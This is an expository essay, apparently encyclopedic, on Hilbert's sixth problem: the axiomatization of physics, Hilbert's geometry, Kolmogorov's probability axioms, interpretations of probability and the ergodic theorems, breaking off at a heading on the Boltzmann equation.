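# Hilbert's sixth problem and the partial axiomatization of physics

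## What Hilbert asked for in 1900

Hilbert's sixth problem is one of 23 problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert set for the mathematics of the twentieth century. He presented ten of them, including the sixth, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in August 1900, and published the full list afterwards. Most of the others concern numbers, equations or shapes. In the sixth, he asked mathematicians to give physics an axiom system, as he had just done for geometry. An axiom system is a list of basic statements from which the other statements of a theory follow by logic alone. Mathematicians have met parts of the request, but nobody has met all of it, and perhaps nobody could, since Hilbert never said what a finished answer would look like. How much remains depends on how one interprets his text, which is about a page long.

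### The text and its three layers

Hilbert (1900) opens the sixth problem in *Mathematical Problems* with a general proposal "to treat in the same manner [as geometry], by means of axioms" the physical sciences "in which mathematics plays an important part". He put two of these in the first rank, the theory of probabilities and mechanics. Probability looks out of place to a modern reader, who thinks of it as mathematics. Drawing on notes from a course Hilbert taught in 1905, the historian Leo Corry explains in *Hilbert's 6th Problem* that Hilbert had in mind the use of probability in the theory of gases, in insurance and in estimating the errors of astronomical observations.

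Hilbert wanted the study of the axioms of probability to go together with "a rigorous and satisfactory development of the method of mean values", above all in the kinetic theory of gases. Kinetic theory explains how a gas behaves by the motion of its molecules. Nobody can follow the molecules one by one, so physicists work with averages. The pressure on a wall is the average push of the molecules that strike it, and the temperature measures the average energy of their disordered motion. These calculations gave good answers, but their steps fell short of proof. The axioms for probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933 supply the first part of what Hilbert asked for, but not the rigorous method of mean values.

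The third layer concerns mechanics. Hilbert pointed to recent books on its foundations by Ernst Mach, Heinrich Hertz, Ludwig Boltzmann and Paul Volkmann. Boltzmann had only indicated the limiting processes that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", and Hilbert asked for them to be worked out with full mathematical rigour. A continuum is matter treated as if it filled space without gaps, as an engineer treats the water in a pipe. In the limiting process, the number of atoms grows without bound while their size shrinks to zero, and the mathematician has to prove that their motion comes ever closer to the motion given by the continuum equations.

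Hilbert also wanted to try the derivation in the other direction, starting from axioms for a material that fills all space continuously and obtaining the laws of rigid bodies as a limit. Later accounts of the problem mostly leave this out, but it shows that he wanted to know which sets of axioms are equivalent and had no fixed view that atoms must come first.

In the rest of the page, Hilbert advises starting with a small number of axioms that cover as many phenomena as possible, then adding others to reach the more special theories. He also recommends surveying all the logically possible theories, including those far from reality, and proving that each new axiom is compatible with the old ones. Hilbert thought physicists were careless about compatibility. He said that, pressed by their experiments, they bring in new hypotheses and rely on the experiments themselves, or on "a certain physical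 intuition", to avoid contradictions. He had put it more rudely in a December 1899 letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, which Corry quotes, saying that physicists who set up one axiom after another without checking "often allow sheer nonsense to appear in their investigations".

### The model: Hilbert's geometry of 1899

What "in the same manner" means can be seen in a short book that Hilbert published in June 1899, in English Hilbert's *The Foundations of Geometry* (1902). Euclid had begun by defining a point as that which has no part. Hilbert began with three kinds of things, called them points, straight lines and planes, and did not define them at all. Everything one may assume about them stands in the axioms, of which there are twenty, in five groups:

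- axioms of connection, such as that two points determine a line;
- axioms of order, which govern the word "between";
- the axiom of parallels, by which exactly one line through a given point misses a given line in the same plane;
- axioms of congruence, which govern when two segments, angles or triangles match;
- an axiom of continuity, by which a short segment, laid end to end often enough, passes the end of any longer one.

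Because the terms "point" and "line" have no meaning beyond what the axioms give them, anything that satisfies the axioms can serve as points and lines. Hilbert told Frege that they might as well be "love, law, chimney-sweep", and that Pythagoras' theorem would be true of them if they obeyed the axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* explains the joke's serious use. A proof in Hilbert's sense depends only on how the axioms connect the terms, so it remains a proof when someone gives the terms new meanings. Mathematicians can therefore test the axioms by reinterpreting their terms.

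Consistency means that no chain of reasoning from the axioms ends in a contradiction. For plane geometry, Hilbert read "point" as a pair of numbers (x, y), "line" as a ratio of three numbers u : v : w with u and v not both zero, and "the point lies on the line" as the equation ux + vy + w = 0. He needed only the real numbers that can be reached from 1 by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the operation that turns ω into √(1 + ω²). Under this reading every axiom becomes a true statement about numbers, so a contradiction derived from the axioms of geometry would also give a contradiction in arithmetic.

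Geometry is consistent if arithmetic is, and this result remains conditional. Hilbert made the consistency of arithmetic the second problem on his list and expected a direct proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent axiom system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof by reinterpretation shows only that one theory is consistent if another is, and a consistency proof for a physical theory would usually be of this kind.

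An axiom is independent if the others do not suffice to prove it. To show this one looks for an interpretation in which the others are true and the suspect is false. Hilbert's example for triangles needs nothing beyond school algebra. The suspect is the rule that two triangles match if two sides and the angle between them match. Keep ordinary points, lines and angles, but let the length of a segment whose ends differ by a in the x direction and by b in the y direction be

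√((a + b)² + b²)

instead of the usual √(a² + b²). Lengths along any one line still add up as they should, and the axioms other than the one behind the triangle rule all hold. Now take O = (0, 0), A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (½, ½). The triangles OAC and OBC share the side OC. The sides AC and BC both have length ½ under the new formula, and the angles at C are both right angles. By the rule, OA and OB ought to be equal. But OA has length 1 and OB has length √2. No proof of the triangle rule from the other axioms can exist, because such a proof would apply here too and would give a false result.

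When Hilbert required completeness in 1899, he meant that one should be able to derive from the axioms all the theorems that geometers already knew. Corry warns against reading the word in the technical sense that Gödel later gave it. Hilbert also stated that none of his axioms followed from the rest, but other mathematicians soon found redundancies. According to Corry, this bothered him little, because he cared mainly about how the groups of axioms depend on one another, and he saw each group as a distinct part of our intuition of space.

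### What carries over to physics

Hilbert saw the step from geometry to physics as a small one, because he already counted geometry as a natural science. He told his students in 1891 that space is "given to me through the senses". His favourite example, which Corry traces through years of lectures, was Carl Friedrich Gauss's measurement of the angles of a triangle formed by three mountain peaks. Hilbert took the result as good evidence that Euclid's geometry is true of physical space. He also allowed that a later measurement might disagree, and said that the axiom of parallels would then probably be the one to change.

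An independence proof helps physicists revise a theory. If the axiom of parallels is independent of the others, a physicist can replace it, keep the rest, and know in advance that the new system is consistent if the old one is. Without that knowledge, a surprising experiment casts doubt on the whole theory, and nobody can tell which assumption to give up. The demand for consistency also applies to physics, and it probably matters more there than in geometry because, as Hilbert noted, physicists add assumptions as they go.

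Completeness is harder to require in physics than in geometry, because axioms that cover every known physical fact in one decade may cover only some of the facts known in the next. Geometers in 1899 had a settled body of theorems, so they could check whether the axioms yielded them all. Hilbert conceded that mechanics had no such settled body in a course that same year, when he said that the arrangement of its basic concepts was still changing. Relativity and quantum mechanics, both less than thirty years away, would change it far more than he could have expected.

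Hilbert held that consistency is enough for truth in mathematics: if the axioms for a kind of number never lead to a contradiction, numbers of that kind exist. This criterion does not carry over to physics, where a consistent theory of gases may describe no real gas. Frege objected to it even in mathematics, arguing that one can consistently describe a being that is intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent without showing that such a being exists. Philosophers still argue about who was right within mathematics. Outside mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everybody would side with Frege, presumably including Hilbert.

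Unlike a geometry of love, law and chimney-sweeps, a physical axiom system therefore needs a link between its undefined terms and things that people measure. Hilbert knew this, and wrote to Frege that applying a theory to the world takes "a certain measure of good will and tactfulness", as when one lets light rays stand for straight lines. Hertz, from whom Hilbert had learned much, had been more careful. He described physical theories as pictures that we make of nature, and said that a picture should be permissible, which roughly means consistent; correct, so that what follows from it matches what follows in nature; and appropriate, that is, distinct and simple. A mathematician working alone can settle whether a picture is permissible and can do something to make it appropriate, but checking that it is correct takes experiments.

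### Particles, densities and fluids

The limiting processes in the third layer of the problem connect three descriptions that physicists use for the same gas. In the most detailed one, the gas consists of N separate particles. Its state is a list of N positions and N velocities, or 6N numbers in ordinary space, and Newton's laws determine how the list changes. The next description replaces the list with a single function, the statistical density f(t, x, v), which gives the number of particles near position x with velocity near v at time t. The Boltzmann equation, published in 1872, governs how f changes as particles fly freely and collide. The coarsest description drops the individual velocities as well. Adding up f over all velocities at a given place gives the density ρ of the fluid there. The average of v is the fluid's velocity u, and the average of |v − u|² is, up to a constant factor,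 its temperature. These quantities depend only on time and place, and they appear in the equations of continuous fluids, which are the Euler equations without internal friction and the Navier–Stokes equations with it.

Each description should follow from the more detailed one, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians Crack 125-Year-Old Problem, Unite Three Physics Theories* explained to general readers in April 2025. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma had just joined the two steps into one derivation. Hilbert's text mentions atoms and continua but not the Boltzmann equation, which is the middle level, so a direct proof from particles to fluids would answer it just as well. In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, Alexander Gorban (2018) thinks that Hilbert took the middle level for granted, but he adds that it can be left out and that Laure Saint-Raymond and her coauthors were developing a way to do so.

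### Rival readings of the request

Corry reads the sixth problem as a programme of work. Mathematicians would take the existing physical theories one at a time, once each had matured, and find out what it assumes and whether the assumptions are compatible and all needed. Hilbert said in 1905 that scientists, unlike housebuilders, first make comfortable rooms to move about in and shore up the foundations when signs of weakness appear. The physicist Max Born, who knew Hilbert well, explained in 1922 that the word "axiom" put his colleagues off because it sounded like final truth, whereas Hilbert meant that one should state one's assumptions at the start and then stop to check them.

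Corry's evidence, mostly lecture notes, is strong. It shows that Hilbert worked on the axioms of physics from at least 1894 until 1932, longer than on any other idea on the list. The 1905 course alone ranged from mechanics and thermodynamics through electrodynamics to insurance and psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. The notes make it hard to believe earlier writers, who had often treated the sixth problem as a slip or a curiosity, or the historian Stephen Brush, who concluded that even Hilbert's solution of the Boltzmann equation in 1912 was just one more application of a mathematical technique he was then developing. This settles what Hilbert did with the problem, but it is weaker evidence about how a reader in 1900, who had only the published text, should have understood it.

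Hilbert wrote of physical sciences in the plural, which gives the programme reading some support. The English wording that Gorban quotes describes these as sciences in which mathematics "already today" plays an important part. The words "already today", which are missing from the 1902 translation, suggest that Hilbert meant theories already in use.

A second reading is that Hilbert asked for one foundation from which all of physics follows. Gorban calls the problem "definitely" a programmatic call for axioms for existing theories, but he also proposes to take its title seriously. The title, "Mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics", refers to physics as a whole, and Hilbert was too experienced a writer to have chosen it carelessly. On this reading, the aim is to find the one theory of which our universe is an instance. Gorban does not promise that such a theory exists, and physicists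 may be left permanently with a web of standard models that contradict one another in places.

Hilbert's later work gives only limited support to the reading that he wanted a single foundation for physics. On 20 November 1915 he presented to the scientific society in Göttingen what he regarded as an axiomatic foundation for the whole of physics. It contained his version of the equations of general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein presented the final form of his own equations five days later. Many historians have taken the "axiomatic method" of Hilbert's 1915 work to be simply the derivation of fourteen field equations from two axioms. *Hilbert's Axiomatic Method and His "Foundations of Physics"* rejects this, citing lecture courses going back at least to 1905 in which the phrase also meant a logical investigation of theories. What Hilbert wrote in 1900 also fits a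 single foundation poorly. He wanted a small number of axioms to cover a large class of phenomena, but he expected to add others for the special theories. He also told mathematicians to study theories that are not true of the world, which someone looking only for the one true theory would have no reason to do.

The narrowest reading keeps only the two questions that Hilbert named: the axioms of probability, with their use in statistical physics, and the limits that lead from atoms to continua. Gorban separates these two from the general call, and mathematicians who work on gases prefer them because it is possible to tell when they have been answered. Hilbert's own lecture supports this preference. In its introduction he required that it be possible to establish the correctness of a solution in a finite number of steps, from hypotheses contained in the statement of the problem. The general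 request fails that test. Corry calls it "a general task for whose complete fulfillment Hilbert set no clear criteria". The two questions come much closer to passing. But the narrow reading reduces mechanics to a single limit and omits the rest of physics, although Hilbert introduced both questions as particular matters within a larger job.

This disagreement carries over into lists that give the status of each of Hilbert's problems. A compiler who follows Corry has to class the sixth with the fourth and the twenty-third, as too vague ever to be called solved. If the problem is read as a demand for a single foundation, it has to be marked open, since physicists have no accepted theory that joins general relativity with quantum field theory, the framework for all the known forces except gravity. Scientific American even questions whether mathematical physicists could ever be sure that they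 had met the challenge in its broad form.

A list that reduces the sixth problem to the two questions can treat them as separate entries. It then counts the axioms of probability as solved in 1933 and dates the passage from atoms to continua to 2025, sometimes with a question mark. Part of the doubt is about physics, because the derivation treats atoms as small balls that obey Newton's laws, as Hilbert would have in 1900, while real atoms obey quantum mechanics. Separating the questions also tends to hide the "method of mean values". Hilbert attached this method to the probability axioms but intended it mainly for the theory of gases, so a good part of what he asked for under probability is answered, if at all, under the passage from atoms to continua.

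## Kolmogorov's axioms for probability

When Hilbert asked for axioms of probability, textbooks still used the definition that Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre had given in the 1710s. The probability of an event is the number of equally likely cases in which it happens divided by the total number of equally likely cases, so a die shows an even number with probability 3/6. De Moivre derived two rules from this definition. By the addition rule, the probability that one of two events that cannot both happen occurs is the sum of their probabilities. By the multiplication rule, the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given that A has happened. When there were infinitely many cases, mathematicians compared lengths or areas instead of counting.

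### What was unsettled

The weak spot in this definition is the phrase "equally likely", which already contains the idea that it should define. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in a textbook of 1889 how much depends on it. Draw a chord at random across a circle of radius 1. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Each side of the triangle lies at distance 1/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that. There are at least three ways to go on:

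- Choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer if its second end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a direction at random, then choose the chord's distance from the centre at random between 0 and 1. The chord is longer if the distance is below 1/2. The probability is 1/2.
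- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls in the inner disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct. Each uses "at random" to mean a different experiment, and the definition of probability by equally likely cases does not determine which to choose. As late as 1912, Henri Poincaré wrote that "one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability".

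Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933 in a short German book, the *Grundbegriffe*. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces earlier attempts to axiomatize probability. Hilbert had cited Georg Bohlmann, who lectured on insurance mathematics at Göttingen and called the addition and multiplication rules axioms where others had called them theorems. According to *On the Contributions of Georg Bohlmann to Probability Theory* (Krengel, 2011), Bohlmann also seems to have been the first to give the modern definition of independence for any number of events. The article Hilbert cited came out only after his Paris lecture, and Krengel (2026) concludes that the article itself was unimportant to Hilbert, who apparently just wanted to quote Bohlmann.

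In his 1907 dissertation under Hilbert, Ugo Broggi kept the addition rule as an axiom and believed he had proved that the rule for two events implies the rule for infinitely many, which is false. Émile Borel studied infinite sequences of coin tosses in 1909, but he was reluctant to assume the infinite addition rule because he saw nothing absurd in infinitely many zero probabilities adding up to more than zero. In 1917 Sergei Bernstein started instead from qualitative axioms about the probabilities of propositions, and in 1919 Richard von Mises started from the frequencies of results in long series of trials.

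The idea closest to Hilbert's geometry came from the statistician Evgeny Slutsky in 1922. He proposed removing the word "probability" from the mathematics. One would assign each case a number, called its "valence", and require only that the valences of its subcases add up to its own. Probability would then be one interpretation of the theory among several, as light rays are one interpretation of straight lines. Maurice Fréchet had meanwhile extended the theory of area and volume beyond geometry, so that one could measure subsets of any set. Shafer and Vovk therefore call Kolmogorov's book a synthesis. In 1937 Fréchet similarly thought that the ideas had been there since Borel, and that Kolmogorov's achievement was to bring them together and take responsibility for the claim that nothing more was needed.

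### The six axioms

Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), the English edition of the book, begins by declaring that one should develop probability from axioms "in exactly the same way as Geometry and Algebra", and refers the reader to Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry*. The undefined things are a set Ω of outcomes (Kolmogorov wrote E) and a family F of subsets of Ω, which he called random events. For two tosses of a coin, the outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses agree" is the subset containing HH and TT. The axioms are:

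- I. If A and B are events, then "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B" are events too.
- II. The whole set Ω is an event.
- III. Every event A has a number P(A), its probability, which is zero or more.
- IV. P(Ω) = 1.
- V. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- VI. If each event in an endless sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … contains the next one, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0.

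The triple (Ω, F, P) is called a probability space. For any event A, Axioms IV and V imply that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), because A and "not A" share no outcomes and together make up Ω. If A lies inside B, then P(A) is at most P(B), because B consists of A and the part of B outside A, and that part has a probability of zero or more.

Given the first five axioms, Axiom VI is equivalent to an addition rule for infinitely many events. Suppose that no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … overlap and that their union A is also an event. Let Rₙ be what remains of A after removing the first n events. By Axiom V, P(A) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ). The remainders shrink, and no outcome stays in all of them, so by Axiom VI, P(Rₙ) tends to 0 and P(A) equals the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …. Mathematicians call this property countable additivity and Axiom V alone finite additivity.

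Kolmogorov turned the old multiplication rule into a definition, so it is not among his axioms. The conditional probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A) when P(A) > 0, and A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Independence of three or more events requires more than the independence of each pair. In two tosses of a fair coin, let A be "the first is a head", B "the second is a head" and C "both agree". Each event has probability 1/2, and each pair happens together with probability 1/4, as independence requires. But all three also happen together with probability 1/4, where independence would give 1/8. The construction is due to Bernstein. Kolmogorov thought independence gave probability theory its own character, since without it the theory is just a special case of measure theory. He also called the question of when real events may be treated as independent one of the most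 important problems in the philosophy of science, but set it aside as beyond the scope of his book.

The tests of consistency, independence and completeness that Hilbert had applied to geometry can also be applied to Kolmogorov's axioms. Kolmogorov proved them consistent with the smallest possible example, a space with one outcome, whose only events are Ω with probability 1 and the empty set with probability 0. This proof is easy, but the spaces used in practice depend on the theory of real numbers and sets, so their consistency is as conditional as that of Hilbert's geometry. Axiom VI is independent of the rest. Let the outcomes be the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and count as events only the finite sets, with probability 0, and the sets that leave out finitely many numbers, with probability 1. Axioms I to V hold, but Axiom VI fails because the events "n or more" all have probability 1 even though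 no number belongs to every one of them. Kolmogorov did not want completeness, because a die and a gas need different probability spaces and his axioms had to be true of both.

### Tossing a coin for ever

If a fair coin is tossed forever, each outcome is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. An event that depends only on the first n tosses has probability k/2ⁿ, where k is the number of length-n sequences for which the event occurs. No fixed number of tosses is sure to decide whether a head ever comes up. That event is the union of infinitely many events, in which the first head comes at toss 1, toss 2, toss 3, and so on. Axiom I guarantees only finite unions, so Kolmogorov turned to what he called Borel fields, families that also contain the union of any infinite sequence of their members. He proved that probabilities obeying all six axioms extend in exactly one way to the smallest Borel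 field containing the original events. Countable additivity then gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so a head eventually comes up with probability 1.

For a fair coin, one can avoid the infinite sum. If no head ever comes up, none comes up in the first n tosses, so the probability of no head is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n. No positive number is that small, so the probability is zero. The argument requires "no head ever" to be an event, but it does not require Axiom VI.

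Countable additivity is indispensable for some problems involving infinitely many trials. In *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Vovk (2026) considers an infinite sequence of trials in which an event has probability 0 on each trial. Under Axioms I to V, the probability that the event occurs within any fixed number of trials is also 0, but Vovk shows that these axioms allow it to occur at some point with probability 1. Axiom VI excludes this because, under countable additivity, that probability is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0.

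Statements about the long-run frequency of heads for a fair coin also require Axiom VI. Borel's theorem of 1909, the strong law of large numbers, states that the share of heads tends to 1/2 with probability 1. A standard calculation shows that after n tosses the share differs from 1/2 by a tenth or more with probability at most 1875/n². The sum of these bounds over all tosses after the Nth is below 1875/N, which tends to 0 as N grows. So with probability 1 the share eventually stays within a tenth of 1/2, and the same reasoning works for any smaller margin. This argument uses Axiom VI because it adds bounds for infinitely many tosses. With Axioms I to V alone, one could consistently assign the convergence any probability from 0 to 1, because every finite sequence of tosses has some continuations in which the share tends to 1/2 and others in which it does not.

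Under countable additivity, some sets of outcomes cannot be assigned a probability. Giuseppe Vitali proved this for lengths in 1905, and his argument carries over to infinite sequences of fair coin tosses. Two sequences belong to the same class if they differ in only finitely many tosses. Let V be a set containing exactly one sequence from each class. Such a set exists by the axiom of choice, a usual assumption of set theory. For each finite list of toss numbers, turning over the results at those places in every sequence of V produces a copy of V. The finite lists can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and so can the copies. No two copies overlap, and together they contain every sequence. Since the coin is fair, turning over results should not change probabilities, so if V had probability p, every copy would too. Then p + p + p + … would have to equal 1, but this sum is 0 if p is 0 and infinite otherwise.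 V therefore cannot be an event, which is why a probability space needs the family F and cannot simply use all subsets of Ω. With finite additivity alone there would be no contradiction, as p could be 0.

Kolmogorov limited himself "arbitrarily" to models satisfying Axiom VI, because researchers had found this expedient. He acknowledged that experience did not require the axiom. Any observable process, he wrote, yields only finitely many events, and most members of a Borel field are "ideal events" with no counterpart in the outside world.

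### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

The quotient P(A and B)/P(A) is undefined when P(A) is 0, yet physicists often condition on such events, for instance when they fix the exact energy of a gas. Bertrand had also shown that this kind of conditioning can lead to conflicting answers. Suppose two points are chosen at random on a sphere, and we want the probability that they lie within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. The share of the sphere's surface that lies this close to a given point is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. But one can also argue that the great circle through both points may be treated as known. It consists of 2160 arcs of 10 minutes, and the second point is close enough if it falls in either of the two arcs next to the first. This gives a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, over four hundred times as large.

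Borel found the mistake in 1909. A great circle has no width, so the probability of landing on it is zero, and one has to consider a thin bundle of great circles through the first point instead. The bundle is widest 90 degrees from that point and narrows to nothing at the point, so the second point is much less likely to be near the first than a uniform spread along the circle would suggest.

Kolmogorov's general solution was to condition on an experiment instead of a single event. Let u be the result of the experiment and y the quantity of interest. The conditional expectation of y given u is a quantity that depends only on u and has the same average as y over every set of results with positive probability. Suppose y is the score of a die and u shows only whether the score is odd or even. Then the conditional expectation is 3 for odd and 4 for even, and its overall average is 3.5, the same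 as the average score. The definition still works when each value of u has probability 0, because it refers only to sets of values with positive probability. Otton Nikodym had proved in 1930 that such a quantity always exists, and any two such quantities are equal with probability 1. The conditional probability of an event is the conditional expectation of y when y is defined as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

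The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox concerns a uniformly random point on a sphere. If an experiment reveals which meridian circle the point lies on, the conditional density of its latitude is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, so the point lies within 30 degrees of the equator with probability one half. If another experiment measures the point's distance from the plane of that same circle and finds it to be zero, the conditional distribution is uniform around the circle, and the probability is one third. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different experiments, and the circle by itself has no conditional distribution.

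Shafer and Vovk think that Kolmogorov's explanation cannot fully replace Borel's. Borel first asked how one would make the measurement, and with what errors, and only then took the limit. Later mathematicians found strange spaces in which Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities cannot be combined into a sensible probability for each result of the experiment, and had to add conditions to exclude those spaces. Borel's approach seems safer for physics, because no instrument measures a longitude exactly.

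### What the numbers mean

Each of Bertrand's three ways of drawing a random chord gives a valid probability space, and the axioms provide no basis for choosing among them. The axioms also do not determine what a probability is, since the masses of the parts of a plate with a total mass of 1 satisfy all of them.

Von Mises wanted to define probability as a frequency. His basic object was the collective, an endless sequence of results in which the share of each result tends to a limit that stays the same in any subsequence one selects without knowing the future. The sequence head, tail, head, tail and so on is not a collective, although its share of heads tends to 1/2, because a gambler who bets only on odd-numbered tosses always wins. Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church later made the notion rigorous by restricting the rules of selection. But Jean Ville replied in 1939 that a gambler can also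 vary the stakes, and he constructed collectives in which heads never fall behind tails, a bias that such a gambler can exploit. Shafer and Vovk think this refutes the claim that collectives can serve as the foundation of probability. In the 1960s, Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff returned to the question of what makes a single sequence random, using the shortest computer program that produces the sequence. Gorban notes that the foundation had "seemed to be finalized" until then.

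The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti took a probability to be a person's degree of belief, measured by the bets the person would accept. Your probability for A is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A happens. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and you price A at 0.3, B at 0.3 and "A or B" at 0.7. I sell you the ticket on "A or B" and buy the other two from you. Whatever happens, the payments on the tickets cancel and you lose 0.1. You are safe from such losses only if your prices satisfy Axioms IV and V.

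A finite number of bets yields only finite additivity, and de Finetti refused to go further. Suppose you think that a lottery is equally likely to draw any of the numbers 1, 2, 3, …. Each must have probability 0, since enough copies of any positive number add up to more than 1. By countable additivity the total would be 0, not 1, so this opinion violates Axiom VI. De Finetti saw no reason why an axiom of logic should rule it out. One reply is that you would give away every ticket for nothing and be certain to pay out 1, but he could answer that nobody can trade infinitely many tickets. I think a practical reply is more persuasive, which is that without countable additivity probability theorists would lose the strong law of large numbers and much else that they use. This does not show that the opinion about the lottery is irrational, and Kolmogorov, who called Axiom VI expedient, never said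 it was. Another objection to de Finetti is that a gas exerts the same pressure whatever anyone believes. He answered that people who consider the order of the trials irrelevant will, after seeing enough of them, expect future frequencies close to those they have observed. That explains why people agree, but it does not explain the behavior of the gas.

Kolmogorov's own view takes up about two pages of the book. He considers conditions that can be repeated without limit, and links probability to experience by two principles. Principle A is that one can be practically certain that the frequency of an event in a large number of repetitions will differ only slightly from its probability. Principle B is that one can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not happen in a single trial. He uses Principle A to motivate the first five axioms. For instance, if two events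 cannot both happen, their frequencies add, so their probabilities should add.

Borel and Paul Lévy had argued that Principle B makes Principle A unnecessary. In n independent trials, the frequency differs from the probability by more than ε with probability at most 1/(4nε²). With a million trials and a margin of one hundredth, this risk is at most 1 in 400, and with more trials it becomes small enough to ignore by Principle B. Vovk replies that this argument treats the whole series of trials as a single experiment, and Kolmogorov never expressly allowed Principle B to be applied that way. The explanation he finds most convincing is that Kolmogorov kept Principle A because it offers a way to measure probabilities, and so a reason for the axioms. Vovk also found a slip, or at least a tension, in Kolmogorov's remark that an event of probability 0 may well occur in a long enough series of trials.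 He proves that the remark is compatible with Axioms I to V, which the book had stated by then, but conflicts with Axiom VI, which comes a chapter later.

German philosophers had long objected to anything like Principle B because improbable things do happen. Borel answered that one may neglect a probability of 10⁻⁶ in human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. I doubt anyone can do physics without some such rule, though the exact numbers are a matter of taste. A harder objection is that some processes, such as the path of a particular share price, happen only once. Shafer and Vovk think this helps explain why so few people adopted Kolmogorov's philosophy along with his axioms.

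### Mean values and the ergodic theorems

Hilbert had asked for a rigorous method of mean values along with the axioms. In Kolmogorov's theory, a mean value is the expectation of a quantity, its average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A pressure gauge averages molecular impacts over time in one particular gas, while a physicist calculates an average over all the states the gas could be in at the given energy. Beyond Kolmogorov's definition, physicists need a reason why these two averages should agree.

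The ergodic theorems are about this. Let T be a rule that moves each outcome ω to another one and preserves probability, so that the set of outcomes which T moves into A always has the same probability as A. Let f be a quantity with a finite expectation, and follow its average along the path from ω:

(f(ω) + f(Tω) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹ω)) / n

George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that this average converges as n grows, for all starting points except a set of probability 0. John von Neumann had already proved a somewhat weaker theorem, which appeared in 1932. It states that if the square of f has a finite expectation, the average converges in mean square, meaning that the expected squared difference between the average and its limit tends to 0. In both theorems the limit is the conditional expectation of f given all the events that T leaves unchanged. If every such event has probability 0 or 1, T is ergodic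 and the limit is the expectation of f, so the average over time equals the average over states.

For example, if a point moves round a circle in equal steps, and each step is an irrational fraction of a full turn, the motion is ergodic. In the long run, the point spends a quarter of its time in any given quarter of the circle. If each step is exactly a fifth of a turn, the motion is not ergodic, because the point visits only five places and its averages depend on where it started.

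For a gas of N particles, each outcome is a list of 6N position and velocity coordinates with a given total energy, and Newton's laws determine how the list changes over time. Joseph Liouville's theorem shows that this motion preserves volume in the space of states. It therefore also preserves the probability that physicists build from that volume, so the ergodic theorems apply. These theorems turned a vague hope of Boltzmann's into a precise condition, but they fall short of justifying statistical physics in several ways.

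First, one has to prove that the gas is ergodic. Yakov Sinai did so in 1970 for two hard discs moving in a box whose opposite sides are joined, and Nándor Simányi completed a proof for any number of hard balls in such a box only in 2013. Many other systems are not ergodic. Kolmogorov announced in 1954 that when a typical system with regular motions is slightly disturbed, most of those motions survive.

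Even a proof of ergodicity would not explain why the gauge works, because the theorems concern infinite time and give no general rate of convergence. A litre of air would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to pass near all its possible states, but the gauge settles in a moment. Aleksandr Khinchin offered a better explanation in the 1940s. Measured quantities are mostly sums over a huge number of molecules, and such sums have nearly the same value in almost all states. The average of 10²² independent contributions typically differs from its expectation by about one part in 10¹¹, so it hardly matters whether the gas visits all its states or stays among a few typical ones. Khinchin's argument is strongest when the molecules barely influence one another. Like Birkhoff's theorem, it also relies on Principle B to neglect a set of small or zero probability. It leaves open why volume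 is the right measure of probability, a question similar to the one raised by Bertrand's chords.

### How much of the request this answers

Gorban and Ilya Karlin (2013), in *Exact and Approximate Hydrodynamic Manifolds for Kinetic Equations*, judge that this part of Hilbert's programme, including the statistical physics of gases in equilibrium, is "essentially fulfilled". This seems right to me for the axioms. Fréchet's claim that nothing more was needed was not literally true, since Kolmogorov's treatment of conditional probability was too weak for some later work, and his construction for processes in continuous time did not even make "the path is continuous" an event. But others fixed these problems by adding to the six axioms, without having to replace them. Quantum mechanics, however, uses a different calculus of probabilities, which needs its own axioms.

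Kolmogorov may not have answered the question as Hilbert posed it. Hilbert listed probability among the physical sciences. Kolmogorov got his axioms by separating the mathematics from the physics, much as Slutsky had recommended, and most of his readers kept only the mathematics. Shafer and Vovk (2018) report in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that he complained in 1963 that the axioms' success had led many mathematicians to lose interest in how probability applies to the world.

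I think the verdict is too generous for mean values. Hilbert's example was the kinetic theory of gases, which also has to explain how a gas that starts out of equilibrium changes over time. The ergodic theorems don't help with this. Boltzmann's equation does describe the change, but he derived it by assuming that two molecules about to collide are independent. Whether we can assume this of real molecules is an instance of the question Kolmogorov had set aside.

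## Deriving the Boltzmann equation for short times

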